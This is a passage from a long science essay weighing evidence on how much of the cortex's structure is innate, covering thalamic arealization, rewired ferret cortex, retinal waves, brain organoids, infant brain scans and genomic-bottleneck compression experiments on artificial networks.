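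The older transplants suggest that such a code isn't strictly required. The visual cortex in those experiments came from late embryos and should already have had the visual code, yet fibres carrying touch signals still entered it. Perhaps the code changed after the transplant, or perhaps fibres grow more readily into a matching target but will enter another one if it lies in their path. The second explanation would also fit the ferrets whose visual fibres grew into the auditory system.

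Marcus had suggested that molecular tags might guide the "last mile" of wiring inside an area. Adhesion molecules are the right kind of molecule for this, but the differences in this study are between areas, and matching whole areas to parts of the thalamus requires much less precision. Genes would begin to specify the initial weights if two neighbouring layer 4 cells of the same type had different tags that reliably gave them different and useful inputs.

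### Sensory and association areas

Most of these studies concern the primary sensory areas, which occupy only a small part of the human cortex. Much of the rest is association cortex, which combines information from several senses and supports abstract thought. Many biologists had assumed it develops late, in whatever space the sensory and motor areas leave.

*Competing programs shape cortical sensorimotor–association axis development* (Tsyporin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation, in which two sets of genes compete for the cortical sheet. One set first becomes active around the front of the brain and the temporal lobes at its sides. Its activity spreads inwards and produces the features of association cortex. Soon after it starts, fibres from the sensory and motor parts of the thalamus switch on the other set in the middle of the sheet. Where this happens, the first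 set shuts down and a primary area forms. The primary areas end up as islands in association cortex.

In fetal tissue from humans and macaques, the activity of the two sets of genes became more sharply separated as development went on. The researchers also deleted either SATB2 or ZBTB18 from the cortex of mice. *Two gradients, one cortex* (Paxinos and Kassem, 2026) reports that this abolished the connections between thalamus and cortex. The marker for sensory and motor cortex disappeared, and the marker for association cortex spread into the area where it had been.

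These deletions alone don't prove that the missing fibres were responsible, because SATB2 and ZBTB18 also do other things in cortical cells. The case is stronger because association cortex also expanded in another group of mice, which the researchers engineered to lack structures that link the thalamus to the sensory and motor areas (Barker, 2026, *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race*). Nenad Sestan, a Yale neuroscientist who worked on the study, considers opossums the most important test. They naturally lack a primary motor cortex and have association cortex in its place.

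These results are compatible with the study of Gbx-2 mutants, in which regional markers developed normally without thalamic fibres, because a gene can mark a broad region of the cortex without making it a sensory area. The later results suggest that the cortex can form its main regions without the thalamus, but that the features that distinguish a primary area depend on it. This would also explain why, in human fetuses, the neuron types of V1 are confined to V1 while those of V2 occur widely, since V2 may be closer to what the tissue becomes if no sensory fibres arrive.

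The competition affects architecture directly. SEMA7A, a signaling protein in sensory and motor cortex, binds to PLXNC1, a receptor in association cortex. When researchers grew mouse neurons from the two kinds of cortex side by side, the neurons repelled each other, but neurons from mice that lacked either protein did not. In a developing brain, this repulsion could help keep each territory's long-range connections separate from the other's, and so influence which areas exchange information.

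The balance between the two territories may also depend on timing. Tsyporin and colleagues found that the sensory and motor parts of the thalamus form later in primates than in rodents, relative to the rest of development. Association cortex would then have longer to spread before the competing fibres arrived, which could help explain why humans have so much of it. Evolution would have changed a hyperparameter, without having to design new circuits for abstract thought. Paxinos and Kassem doubt that timing is the whole explanation because hedgehogs, for example, have large and sharply bounded sensory areas even though their thalamic fibres spread out diffusely. The neuroscientist Zoltán Molnár, who was not involved in the study, told Barker that the model will remain incomplete until it accounts for how the thalamus develops.

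Association cortex also varies from area to area, and thalamic fibres are only one influence on it. *A Retinoic Acid Autoregulatory Loop Governing Prefrontal-Motor Arealization* (Yang, Shibata and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from several of the same researchers, examines what distinguishes the prefrontal cortex from the motor cortex behind it. Retinoic acid, which the body makes from vitamin A, promotes the development of the prefrontal cortex. It increases the activity of a gene called MEIS2, which increases the amount of an enzyme that makes more retinoic acid. This loop keeps retinoic acid levels high in the prefrontal cortex.

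Yang and colleagues deleted the mouse version of MEIS2 only in excitatory neurons that had already formed. Fewer neurons then made the enzyme, and the retinoic acid signal weakened. Areas that should have become prefrontal cortex developed partly like motor cortex, in both their connections and their active genes. The parent cells had therefore not permanently fixed each area's identity. Neurons seem to need continuing genetic instructions to keep that identity, and those instructions help determine how the area connects to the rest of the brain. The altered connections are long-range ones between areas, so they are part of the architecture.

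## What the cortex can do before and without normal experience

A list of the genes and cells in an area of cortex can't show whether the area works. Researchers have to record how its neurons respond to stimuli, or test what the animal can do. The most famous tests of this kind are on ferrets whose visual signals had been rerouted to the auditory cortex.

Ferrets suit such experiments because they are born very immature and don't open their eyes for about a month. On the first day after birth, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues destroyed part of the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure where many fibres from the eyes normally end. They also cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes this combination of procedures. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus,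 which still sent fibres to the primary auditory cortex (A1). A1 therefore received signals from the eyes, although the researchers had not operated on A1 itself.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) examined A1 in the grown animals. Many of its neurons responded best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that responded to similar angles were grouped in patches, forming an orientation map as in V1. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, note that the sideways connections within A1 also came to resemble those in V1. But the map was less orderly than a normal one, and according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex*, the auditory thalamus kept its usual arrangement of cells.

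Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) then asked whether ferrets could see with A1. They rewired one side of the brain, which handles the opposite half of the visual field, and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised a light as a light after the researchers destroyed the visual thalamus on the rewired side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired A1, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting lights in that half of the visual field but still responded to sounds. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to distinguish patterns of stripes, though it couldn't resolve stripes as fine as a normal visual pathway can.

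All these tests took place in adults, after months of vision. They rule out starting weights so rigid that A1 could only process sound. But A1 might have started with weights that suited sound, and learning might then have overwritten them. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how A1 responded to the first visual signals that reached it.

### Whether areas really change their function

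Makin and Krakauer argue that such cases show much less change than neuroscientists usually claim. In their view, an area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it doesn't perform in ordinary animals, and affects behaviour by doing so. The ferrets' A1 received new input, and its orientation map might count as a new computation. But the ferrets could notice a light without using the map, and detecting a signal isn't a new computation for A1, which already does so when it processes sound. Sur's group had themselves suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

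This criticism of the test with lights is fair, but distinguishing patterns of stripes takes more than detection. The criticism is also only about a gap in the evidence, since nobody gave the ferrets a task that required the map, and they might have been able to use it.

Makin and Krakauer's explanation also partly supports cortical uniformity. If A1 can process vision because it shares a general operation with V1, then at least the primary sensory areas are fairly uniform. But Makin and Krakauer reject the stronger claim that any patch of young cortex could perform any function. Like Marcus, they question whether the experiment would have worked in prefrontal cortex, which lacks the features that A1 and V1 share.

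They interpret other famous cases the same way. In kittens that had one eye sewn shut for months, the vast majority of V1 neurons came to respond only to the open eye. Many V1 neurons in ordinary kittens already respond to both eyes, so the open eye's existing connections only had to become more effective, though textbooks describe the change as a takeover.

Zhu had cited the abilities of blind people as evidence for a general learner. Makin and Krakauer reply that the visual areas of sighted people may already receive weak signals from touch and hearing, and that extra activity in an area doesn't prove it does anything useful. In one study, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. However, the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the touch area for the reading hand. Makin and Krakauer find this suspicious, because the visual cortex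 shouldn't matter more for touch than the touch cortex does. Such pulses also affect regions beyond their target.

Some children who lose language areas on the left side of the brain to a stroke around birth still develop normal language, using the matching areas on the right. These right-hand areas are active during language tasks in most people, so Makin and Krakauer see no need to suppose that they have taken on a new function. More often, an early stroke causes lifelong disabilities, which would be surprising if healthy young cortex could easily replace whatever was lost.

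Makin and Krakauer say that the right-hemisphere areas have a "latent" capacity for language. In a baby who has never understood a word, this can hardly be knowledge of a language. It might consist of suitable connections, settings and learning rules, all of which Byrnes allows, or it might include useful starting weights. Their evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It counts against the idea that every part of the cortex can do everything, but Byrnes's main claim doesn't require that idea.

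### Tuning before sight

Recordings from animals that have never seen anything test the starting weights more directly. When kittens first open their eyes, about a week after birth, many neurons in their V1 already respond more strongly to edges at one angle than at others. The same is true of ferrets. Some light passes through closed eyelids, but Roy and colleagues cite work showing that ferrets develop this preference even when kept in darkness from before the age at which such light could affect V1. However, when ferrets first open their eyes, their neurons are not yet selective for the direction in which an edge moves, and ferrets need to see to acquire this selectivity.

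Orientation maps also form without sight. According to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*, they develop normally in kittens deprived of vision for their first three weeks, but deteriorate if the deprivation lasts longer. *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity* cites recordings from ferrets in which each animal's map kept the same layout for many weeks, even though the earliest responses were weak.

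These findings seem to show that V1 can already do something useful, but they mostly come from averaging a neuron's responses over many presentations. Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues (2022), in *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations*, looked at single presentations instead. They used calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when active, to follow V1 in the same ferrets from before eye opening until several days afterwards. They opened some ferrets' eyes early and showed them moving stripes.

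V1 responded strongly from the start, and the active neurons formed clear patches. But the same stripes activated different patches each time, and the pattern drifted even while the stripes stayed on the screen. Averaging over many presentations revealed a weak orientation map, but the response to a single presentation gave very little information about the angle of the stripes. Four days after the eyes opened, repeated presentations produced much more similar patterns, and different angles were far easier to tell apart.

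An animal has to act on what it sees at the time and can't wait for dozens of repetitions, so the early responses are close to what Byrnes means by useless output. They were still slightly better than chance, because the same stripes evoked patterns that resembled each other more than random patterns did. This would contradict his definition if the rest of the brain could use such a small bias, but nobody has tested that.

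Trägenap and colleagues also compared these responses with V1's spontaneous activity patterns. The two were only loosely related before the ferrets had any visual experience, but became closely aligned after a few days of vision. In the researchers' computer model, this happens because experience matches the incoming fibres to the existing connections between V1 neurons. On this account, V1 starts with an organised internal network and organised inputs, but has to learn how the two fit together.

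Some inhibitory neurons also depend on vision for their tuning. In *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons*, researchers sewed animals' eyelids shut for five to eight days. These animals' inhibitory neurons scored 0.22 on an index where 0 means no preference for any angle, compared with 0.54 in animals that had brief visual experience. The deprived animals' neurons also varied more in their responses from one presentation to the next. The samples were small (four deprived animals and six others), but the result fits the unreliable responses that Trägenap and colleagues found.

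### What retinal waves teach

Even in complete darkness, V1 receives signals from retinal waves. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* reports that researchers have observed these waves in turtles, chicks, rats, mice, ferrets, cats and monkeys. As a wave crosses the retina, nearby cells fire at nearly the same time. If the brain strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, it can use this timing to identify neighbouring retinal cells and sharpen its map of the visual field. It can also separate the fibres of the two eyes, because cells in the same eye fire together more often than cells in different eyes.

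Researchers usually test this with mice that lack the β2 subunit of a receptor on which early retinal waves depend. In these mice, large groups of retinal cells fire almost at once instead of one after another. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reports that, as a result, thalamic fibres spread over a larger patch of cortex than normal, the map of the visual field in V1 is less precise, and the fibres from the two eyes don't separate properly.

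A more selective version of the experiment suggests that developing neurons need particular patterns of activity, not just a certain amount of it. When mice lack the subunit only in the retina, small waves remain, in which close neighbours fire together but distant cells do not. The map of the visual field is then normal in the part of the superior colliculus that receives signals from only one eye, but the fibres of the two eyes still fail to separate. Different features of the waves therefore seem to guide different parts of the wiring, so the waves are instructive in Roy and colleagues' sense, at least in the brainstem.

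Waves also affect the retina's own circuits. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* (Tiriac, Bistrong and colleagues, 2022) found that mice without the β2 subunit lack retinal selectivity for horizontal motion but keep it for vertical motion. It tested several explanations, including a bias in the direction waves travel, but none accounted for the difference.

Some of the evidence is disputed. In a published debate in 2009, *Retinal waves are unlikely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* reported robust waves in the mouse strains that were supposed to lack them. The opposing article, *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, acknowledged that a drug thought to silence the young retina had silenced only about half of its output neurons. The other half kept firing but were no longer synchronized.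 Since the drug reliably prevents the two eyes' fibres from separating, this correction is compatible with the idea that their separation depends on the timing of the activity.

Most of these experiments concern where fibres end, and they don't show that waves teach V1 neurons which angles to prefer. *Neuronal activity is not required for the initial formation and maturation* (Hagihara and colleagues, 2015) is the best evidence against that idea. The study used genetic methods to silence cortical neurons in mice throughout development. The neurons still became selective for orientation, and only later changes to their selectivity depended on spontaneous activity. In most theories of learning from waves, including the model by Albert and colleagues, a cortical neuron's own activity helps determine which of its connections get stronger. If the neurons in this study learned their first preferences,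 they must have done so in some other way.

Chance wiring could make V1 neurons selective for orientation before any visual experience, so this early selectivity doesn't show that genes set the weights. If a V1 neuron receives input from a few randomly picked neighbouring retinal cells that happen to lie roughly in a row, it will respond best to an edge along that row, although neither genes nor learning set the angle. *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity* similarly traces the stable layout of the orientation map to the arrangement of cells in the retina. Units in an untrained artificial network with random weights also respond more to some patterns than to others.

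So the first preferences are compatible with both Byrnes's claim that local wiring is random and the rival claim that genes arrange it. *Rapid development of motion-streak coding in the mouse visual cortex* (2022) reports that higher-order visual areas are also selective for orientation at eye opening, and describes the mechanism as still largely unknown. Comparing inbred mice would help to decide between the two claims.

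The later contribution of spontaneous activity does look like learning, but the waves do more than substitute for real images. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* (2025) reports that the visual cortex of ferrets develops abnormally if they see too soon. If the waves were only a substitute, seeing early should help. V1 seems to need simple signals before complicated ones, and the genes set the order by controlling when the eyes open.

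### Firing sequences in brain organoids

Brain organoids have no sense organs, not even the retina that a ferret in the dark still has. They are small pieces of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, and they form many of the same cell types as a developing brain. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (2025), van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of human organoids on chips with 26,400 recording sites, of which they could use 1,024 at once. One slice came from an eight-month-old organoid.

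The neurons fired in bursts of a few hundred milliseconds, separated by up to several seconds of quiet. The researchers called neurons that fired at least twice in every burst "backbone" neurons. These made up 28% of the neurons on average across eight organoids, though the proportion varied a good deal. They tended to fire in the same order in each burst, and this order remained stable for hours. Drugs that blocked excitatory signals between neurons stopped both the bursts and the sequences.

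Van der Molen and colleagues found similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of touch cortex from newborn mice, but not in flat cultures, which they made by separating cortical cells and letting them reconnect in a dish. In the published version, they conclude that the sequences don't depend on experience and that a "preconfigured architecture" constrains them. The comparison with flat cultures supports this, since it suggests that neurons produce sequences only if they have grown into organised tissue.

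UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), went much further. It says the findings suggest that the brain comes with instructions for navigating and interacting with the world. Tal Sharf, the senior author, compares what his laboratory observed to an operating system.

The organoid recordings don't support the claim that the cortex has built-in instructions for dealing with the world. The sequences repeat, but nobody has shown that any of them represents anything, and an organoid has no body that could benefit from them. A computer's operating system contains none of the user's files, so the comparison to one, if apt, fits a cortex with an innate learning algorithm and no innate knowledge at least as well as it fits a cortex with innate knowledge.

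The organoids may also have learned from their own activity. Over months of activity, connections between neurons that repeatedly fired together may have strengthened. In five of the seven organoids that the researchers tracked over time, the proportion of backbone neurons fell with age, while the neurons' firing became more consistent from burst to burst. An experiment that prevented connections from changing while the organoid grew would show whether the sequences depend on this kind of learning.

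Sharf suggests that the brain could later use such sequences to represent the world. Results from adult animals make this plausible, because their responses to sights and sounds often resemble their spontaneous activity. But in the ferrets that Trägenap and colleagues studied, the two weren't very similar until the animals had been able to see for several days. So at least in ferret V1, the spontaneous patterns weren't a ready-made set of visual responses.

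### What newborn behaviour reveals

If the cortex learns from scratch, something else must produce any useful behaviour that a baby hasn't had time to learn. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that structures below the cortex seemed to control most of what newborns perceive and do. Blumberg and Adolph make the stronger claim that the cortex doesn't yet control a newborn's movements. Part of the evidence comes from infant rats, whose motor cortex responds to limb movements well before it can direct them. According to Byrnes, Blumberg and Adolph think research on early childhood is full of mistakes because psychologists credit the cortex with things the brainstem does.

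Researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. To do so, newborns would have to match a face they can see to their own face, which they have never seen. Many psychologists therefore took the apparent copying as a sign of sophisticated innate knowledge. On the rival account, babies stick out their tongues to explore with their mouths, and they do it whenever something interests them, including lights and music.

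Even if the imitation were real, the brainstem might be responsible for it. Researchers can switch off a mouse's cortex and see which behaviours survive, but they can't do this to a healthy baby, so they usually have to infer which part of the brain is responsible from the timing of development or from experiments on other species.

If Blumberg and Adolph are right, the newborn cortex can't help a baby move in useful ways, which satisfies an important part of Byrnes's definition. But this might be because the cortex contains no useful information or because its signals don't yet control the muscles. A network that has already learned to recognise faces but isn't connected to anything is useless, even though its weights are far from random. The evidence about movement therefore supports Byrnes's claim that the brainstem controls newborn behaviour, but it doesn't show what the cortex contains.

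Delayed control would at least suit a cortex that learns from scratch. During the months when the brainstem is in charge, the cortex could learn from the baby's movements and their effects without its early mistakes causing harm. Delayed control would also suit a cortex that had a genetic head start but still needed to adjust to the baby's particular body.

### Visual categories at two months

Brain scans can reveal information in the cortex that a baby's movements do not. Most babies won't lie still in a scanner unless they are asleep, so until recently researchers had little data on how a baby's cortex responds to what the baby sees. O'Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 130 awake infants at an average age of 2.4 months and 66 at about nine months. They projected 36 images onto the ceiling of the scanner and compared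 the infants' responses with those of adults.

The researchers focused on the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects. At two months, two pictures from the same category already produced more similar patterns of activity there than two pictures from different categories, as expected if the region distinguishes categories. The patterns also reflected whether a picture showed something animate. After the researchers controlled for simpler visual features, the correlation between the patterns and this distinction was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

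The areas of the visual cortex didn't all mature in the order in which adults use them to process objects, from simple features to whole categories, although a learner might be expected to master the early stages first. V1 was the most adult-like region at two months. But while the ventral region, a later stage, already showed signs of categories, the lateral occipital cortex, a middle stage at the side of the brain, showed none in either group of infants. The scanner's signal was about as good in the lateral occipital cortex as in V1, so poor data probably don't explain the difference.

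An earlier study, *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (2024), recorded electrical activity from the scalp and reached a different conclusion. Infants looked at grey images of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars. Reliable responses to faces first appeared at four to six months, and responses to limbs and places at around six to eight months. The researchers took this as a sign that infants learn the categories. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that such recordings may mainly pick up the lateral regions, which mature late. If so, the two studies measured different parts of the cortex, and the later dates don't show that the ventral region lacked categories earlier.

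O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with copies of AlexNet, an artificial network for recognising images. One copy had random weights and others had been trained on photographs. The trained networks matched the infants' brain activity better than the untrained one, even at two months. A version trained without labels gave similar results, which makes the comparison more realistic, since infants who don't understand words have no labels to learn from. In the early visual areas, the infants resembled the untrained network more than adults did, as we would expect if these areas still had a lot to learn.

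The comparison shows that the infants' cortex contains features of a kind that a network can learn from photographs. It does not show that the infants learned them. The features help to tell objects apart, so evolution could have favoured them for the same reason that the network learned them.

O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the categories quickly or start with a mechanism for distinguishing them. They doubt that experience explains everything, because two-month-olds see poorly and have limited colour vision. Byrnes could answer that blurred images still contain plenty of information about categories. At the rate he assumes for three-month-olds, an infant of 2.4 months has been awake for more than three million seconds. Some of the infants were also born early and had seen more of the world than their stated age suggests, because the researchers counted age from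 the due date. But the results held among those born at full term.

We also don't know whether two-month-olds use these categories. Where infants look doesn't reflect the division between animate and inanimate things until the second half of their first year. Before then, the cortex might contain the information without it affecting behaviour. In that case the information wouldn't count as useful output under Byrnes's definition, though it would still give the cortex a considerable head start.

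Scans in the first days after birth would be more informative. Retinal waves are probably too simple to teach the difference between animals and objects. If newborns' ventral cortex already distinguished the two better than an untrained network with a similar architecture, that would be strong evidence that genes had supplied useful starting weights.

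## How much cortical structure the genome could specify

Genes can give the cortex useful starting weights only if the genome has room for them. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, which makes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and roughly 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A complete list of its wiring would include the target neuron of every synapse. Identifying one neuron among 16 billion takes about 34 bits, because 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. The whole list would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, over half a million times what the genome can hold.

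Some of these inputs are rough. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with average cortical counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) notes that the usual whole-brain figure of 86 billion comes from only four brains, and that the true average could be anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly affects the result, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit per synapse.

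The number of synapses matters more. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites an estimate of about 100 trillion spines in the human cortex, which fits the figure of 10¹⁴. But even with ten times fewer synapses, the list would be more than 50,000 times too long. Shortening each entry wouldn't help much either. If every target were among the nearest 100,000 neurons, 17 bits could identify it, but that would only halve the total.

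Other estimates are close to this one. Zador considers the whole brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Cannell compares the genome with how much information synapses in the adult cortex and cerebellum can store. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) considers only the cortex.

| Estimate | Genome (bits) | Brain (bits) | Brain ÷ genome |
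|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation above | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | about 570,000 |
| Zador | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 620,000 |
| Cannell | about 10⁹ | about 10¹⁵ | about 1 million |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | about 10⁹ | at least 10¹⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million |

Zador says the genome is at least a million times too small. His figures give slightly less than that unless each base pair counts as one bit instead of two, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

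A genome can have room to specify all the wiring of a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which neurons connect to which needs about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

### Arbitrary wiring and regular wiring

There are at most 2 to the power of 6 billion different genomes of 6 billion bits. Because 16 billion neurons can be wired in vastly more ways, these genomes could specify only a tiny fraction of the possible wirings. If useful wiring were as irregular as a typical random plan, evolution could not have encoded it.

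But useful wiring may be much more regular than that, and a short rule can specify regular wiring on any scale. Zador's example is a grid in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, and the same rule works for a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. Similarly, the genome doesn't specify the position of every cell in the heart, yet the heart doesn't have to learn to pump.

Suppose a cortex has 180 areas, and genes give each area 100 settings, such as its size, its learning rate and its proportion of each type of neuron. If each setting takes 8 bits, enough for 256 values, they take up 18,000 bytes in total. Adding an 8-bit strength for the link from every area to every area takes another 180 × 180 = 32,400 bytes. The total is about 50 kilobytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the genome.

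More detailed plans would also fit in the genome. With 40 types of neuron, a table of how likely each type is to connect to each type has 1,600 entries. A separate table for every area would take 288 kilobytes at 8 bits per entry, leaving plenty of room for the varied local circuits that Marcus proposed. The plans must actually need more space than this, because genes also have to encode the molecules that put these numbers into effect. They also have to share the genome with the instructions for building the rest of the body. But the plans could take up a hundred times more space and still fill only a small part of the genome.

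Specifying the links between cortical areas may require something like a list. Oldham, Fornito and Ball (2025), in *Coming up short*, tested ten simple rules for which regions of the human cortex connect to each other. All of them penalised long links, and most also favoured links between regions that were similar in some way, such as in their gene activity. Across 200 regions of the left hemisphere, the rules reproduced on average only 28% to 44% of the links seen in brain scans, and at most 9% of those longer than 90 millimetres. But a list of which of the 19,900 possible links between these regions exist would take only about 2.5 kilobytes, so the genome could hold it even if no simple rule can produce it.

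Genes may also adjust such rules. *Brain wiring economics, network organisation and population-level genomics* fitted a similar model to human brains and found a weaker penalty on long connections in people with more of the genetic variants associated with cognitive ability. If the association is causal, the variants change the strength of the penalty and don't specify any particular connection.

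Much less is known about the wiring rules inside an area. *Structural characteristics of local cortical networks wired by distance dependent connectivity rules* calls the findings on local wiring varied and controversial. A synapse is about a thousandth of a millimetre across, while a neuron's branches can extend for centimetres, and no simple instrument covers both scales.

### One bottleneck, two conclusions

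Cannell and Zador start from almost the same numbers but use them to argue opposite sides. Cannell concludes that most cognitive complexity must come from learning, because the genome is far too small to contain it. He adds that only a tiny fraction of the genome can code for brain wiring.

If complexity is measured in bits, the genome can't supply most of it, but learning doesn't necessarily supply the rest. Cannell's figure of 10¹⁵ bits is a capacity, some of which may be unused. Chance could also determine many of the details. For example, in the random mixing that Byrnes uses to explain pattern separation, neither genes nor experience determines which cell connects to which input.

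The number of bits is also a poor measure of importance. A memory of every street in a city contains far more information than a tendency to avoid cliffs, but the tendency may do more to keep a person alive. So even if Cannell is right that nearly all the information in an adult cortex comes from learning, the cortex could still have started with a small amount of very useful innate content.

Zador explains how the bottleneck could help evolution by comparing it to a regularizer, which is anything that keeps a model simple so that it doesn't fit chance details in its data. A straight line through the series 2, 4, 6, 8 has to predict 10 next, as most people would, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can match all four terms and then predict 42. A small genome might similarly force evolution to find general wiring rules. Zador notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger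 than ours, so the human genome could have been larger, and its small size may be an advantage.

This last step is speculative, since genomes may be large or small for reasons unrelated to brains. The bottleneck implies only that a short description must be enough to produce any innate knowledge in the cortex, not that such knowledge exists. Zador's evidence that evolution has found useful rules comes from the abilities of newborn animals, which may depend on the brainstem.

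### Generating a large network from a small one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short description can specify useful weights. They used a small "genomic" artificial network to generate the weights of a much larger one, which performed a task.

Each unit in the large network had a binary label, which the researchers compare to the presence or absence of molecular tags on a neuron. The genomic network took the labels of two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced all the large network's weights. The only "genes" were the genomic network's own weights, so making the genomic network smaller compressed the large one more.

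They first trained the large network briefly on its task. They then trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights, and started the next round from its imperfect copy. After 500 rounds, they tested the large network with weights generated entirely by the genomic network, before any further training.

The first two tasks were to recognise handwritten digits and to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. Guessing would score 10% on either.

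| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

The 94% result used 1,973 numbers in place of 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights among the connections, the score fell to chance, although the network still learned faster than usual. A suitable range of weights was therefore enough to help learning, much like a good hyperparameter, but the innate skill depended on which weight each connection had.

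Compression also worked for tasks that require action. On the video game BeamRider, the large network had 3.3 million weights and played almost perfectly from the start, even when compressed about 3,500-fold. Results were similar for Space Invaders. The network that controlled a simulated running cheetah was harder to compress. It had only 6,092 weights, and the main experiment compressed them 4.9-fold.

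The results with the simulated cheetah are the best evidence for Zador's idea that compression acts as a regularizer. Ordinary networks often earned their reward by making the cheetah tumble or slide on its back, while networks that started from compressed weights made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much sooner, apparently because they had no odd ways of moving to unlearn.

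The innate weights helped with some new tasks but not others. Weights for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, but weights for photographs cut the time needed to learn house numbers from about 20 passes through the training data to one. Ordinary transfer of the full trained weights worked just as well but passed on 92 times as many numbers.

The benefit came from the early layers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. If the cortex is similar, a genome that specified general features such as edges would help learning more than one that specified particular categories.

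Finally, the researchers simulated a population in which animals that performed better were more likely to survive. Animals with compressed innate weights replaced those with random weights within several dozen generations. The researchers acknowledge that such a simple model can't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

### Rules closer to biology

The genomic network is not a realistic model of development. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) used a rule closer to how neurons recognise each other, W = XOXᵀ. Table X records how active each gene is in each neuron, and table O records how strongly the products of each pair of genes attract or repel each other. Each entry in W is the weight between two neurons, which is the sum of these effects over all pairs of genes. For example, if one neuron makes one unit of molecule 1,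 another makes one unit of molecule 2, and the entry for that pair in O is 0.8, the weight between the neurons is 0.8.

Training changed only the genes' activity and interactions, not the weights directly. This saved few parameters at first, because every neuron needed its own list of gene activity. A simple digit classifier needed 90% of the usual number of parameters to match ordinary training. The researchers then placed the neurons on a grid and let each gene's activity fade with distance from a centre, as it does in many developing tissues. This let three numbers describe each gene's activity across a layer of any size. A larger network compressed about 4,000-fold scored over 80% on digits, better than Shuvaev and colleagues' result at about 1,000-fold compression.

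That success is partly due to the task. A generic method that built the weights from random patterns did about as well for the larger network, so recognising digits seems to need few adjustable numbers, whether or not they represent genes. Another network with gene-based rules reached only 52.5% on the same kind of photographs that Shuvaev and colleagues used, slightly better than the 50.6% reached by an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

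Barabási and colleagues also looked for rules that would help a network learn. The network saw one example of each of five unfamiliar characters and then had to recognise new examples of them. With 25 times fewer parameters, the gene-based version scored 89.3%, about the same as the ordinary version's 89.5%. With 1,000 times fewer, it scored 83.2%.

Byrnes's definition doesn't account well for this kind of innate help. Before the network is given the examples, it has no information about which character belongs to which answer, so its output is no better than chance. It therefore counts as learning from scratch under his definition, even though its rules gave it carefully chosen starting weights. Only a test of how fast it learns would reveal this advantage.

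*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that evolved starting weights made learning about ten times faster, an even larger benefit. But in that model evolution acted directly on the weights, so they didn't have to be encoded in a small genome. In *Model Connectomes* (2025), one language model inherited from another only a record of which connections to keep, about a quarter of them, and this helped it learn from a small amount of text. Even so, a record covering every possible connection in a human cortex would be far too large for the genome.

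Repetition reduces the amount of genetic information needed much further. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) built a network from identical modules and used a small generator for the links between them. The tasks required the network to remember a sequence of ones and zeros, and each new module let it look one step further back. The number of adjustable weights grew with every module under ordinary training but stayed almost constant with the generator, because the links followed nearly the same pattern each time. If the cortex does repeat one circuit many times, as Mountcastle proposed, the genome could specify it in a similarly compact way.

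All these methods except the evolved starting weights depend on calculating how each weight or gene should change to reduce the error, which natural selection can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues also wrote what the large network had learned back into its genome, as if a parent's practice could alter its children's genes. They argue that real evolution can reach a similar result more slowly, by favouring animals that learn a skill quickly until the skill becomes innate.

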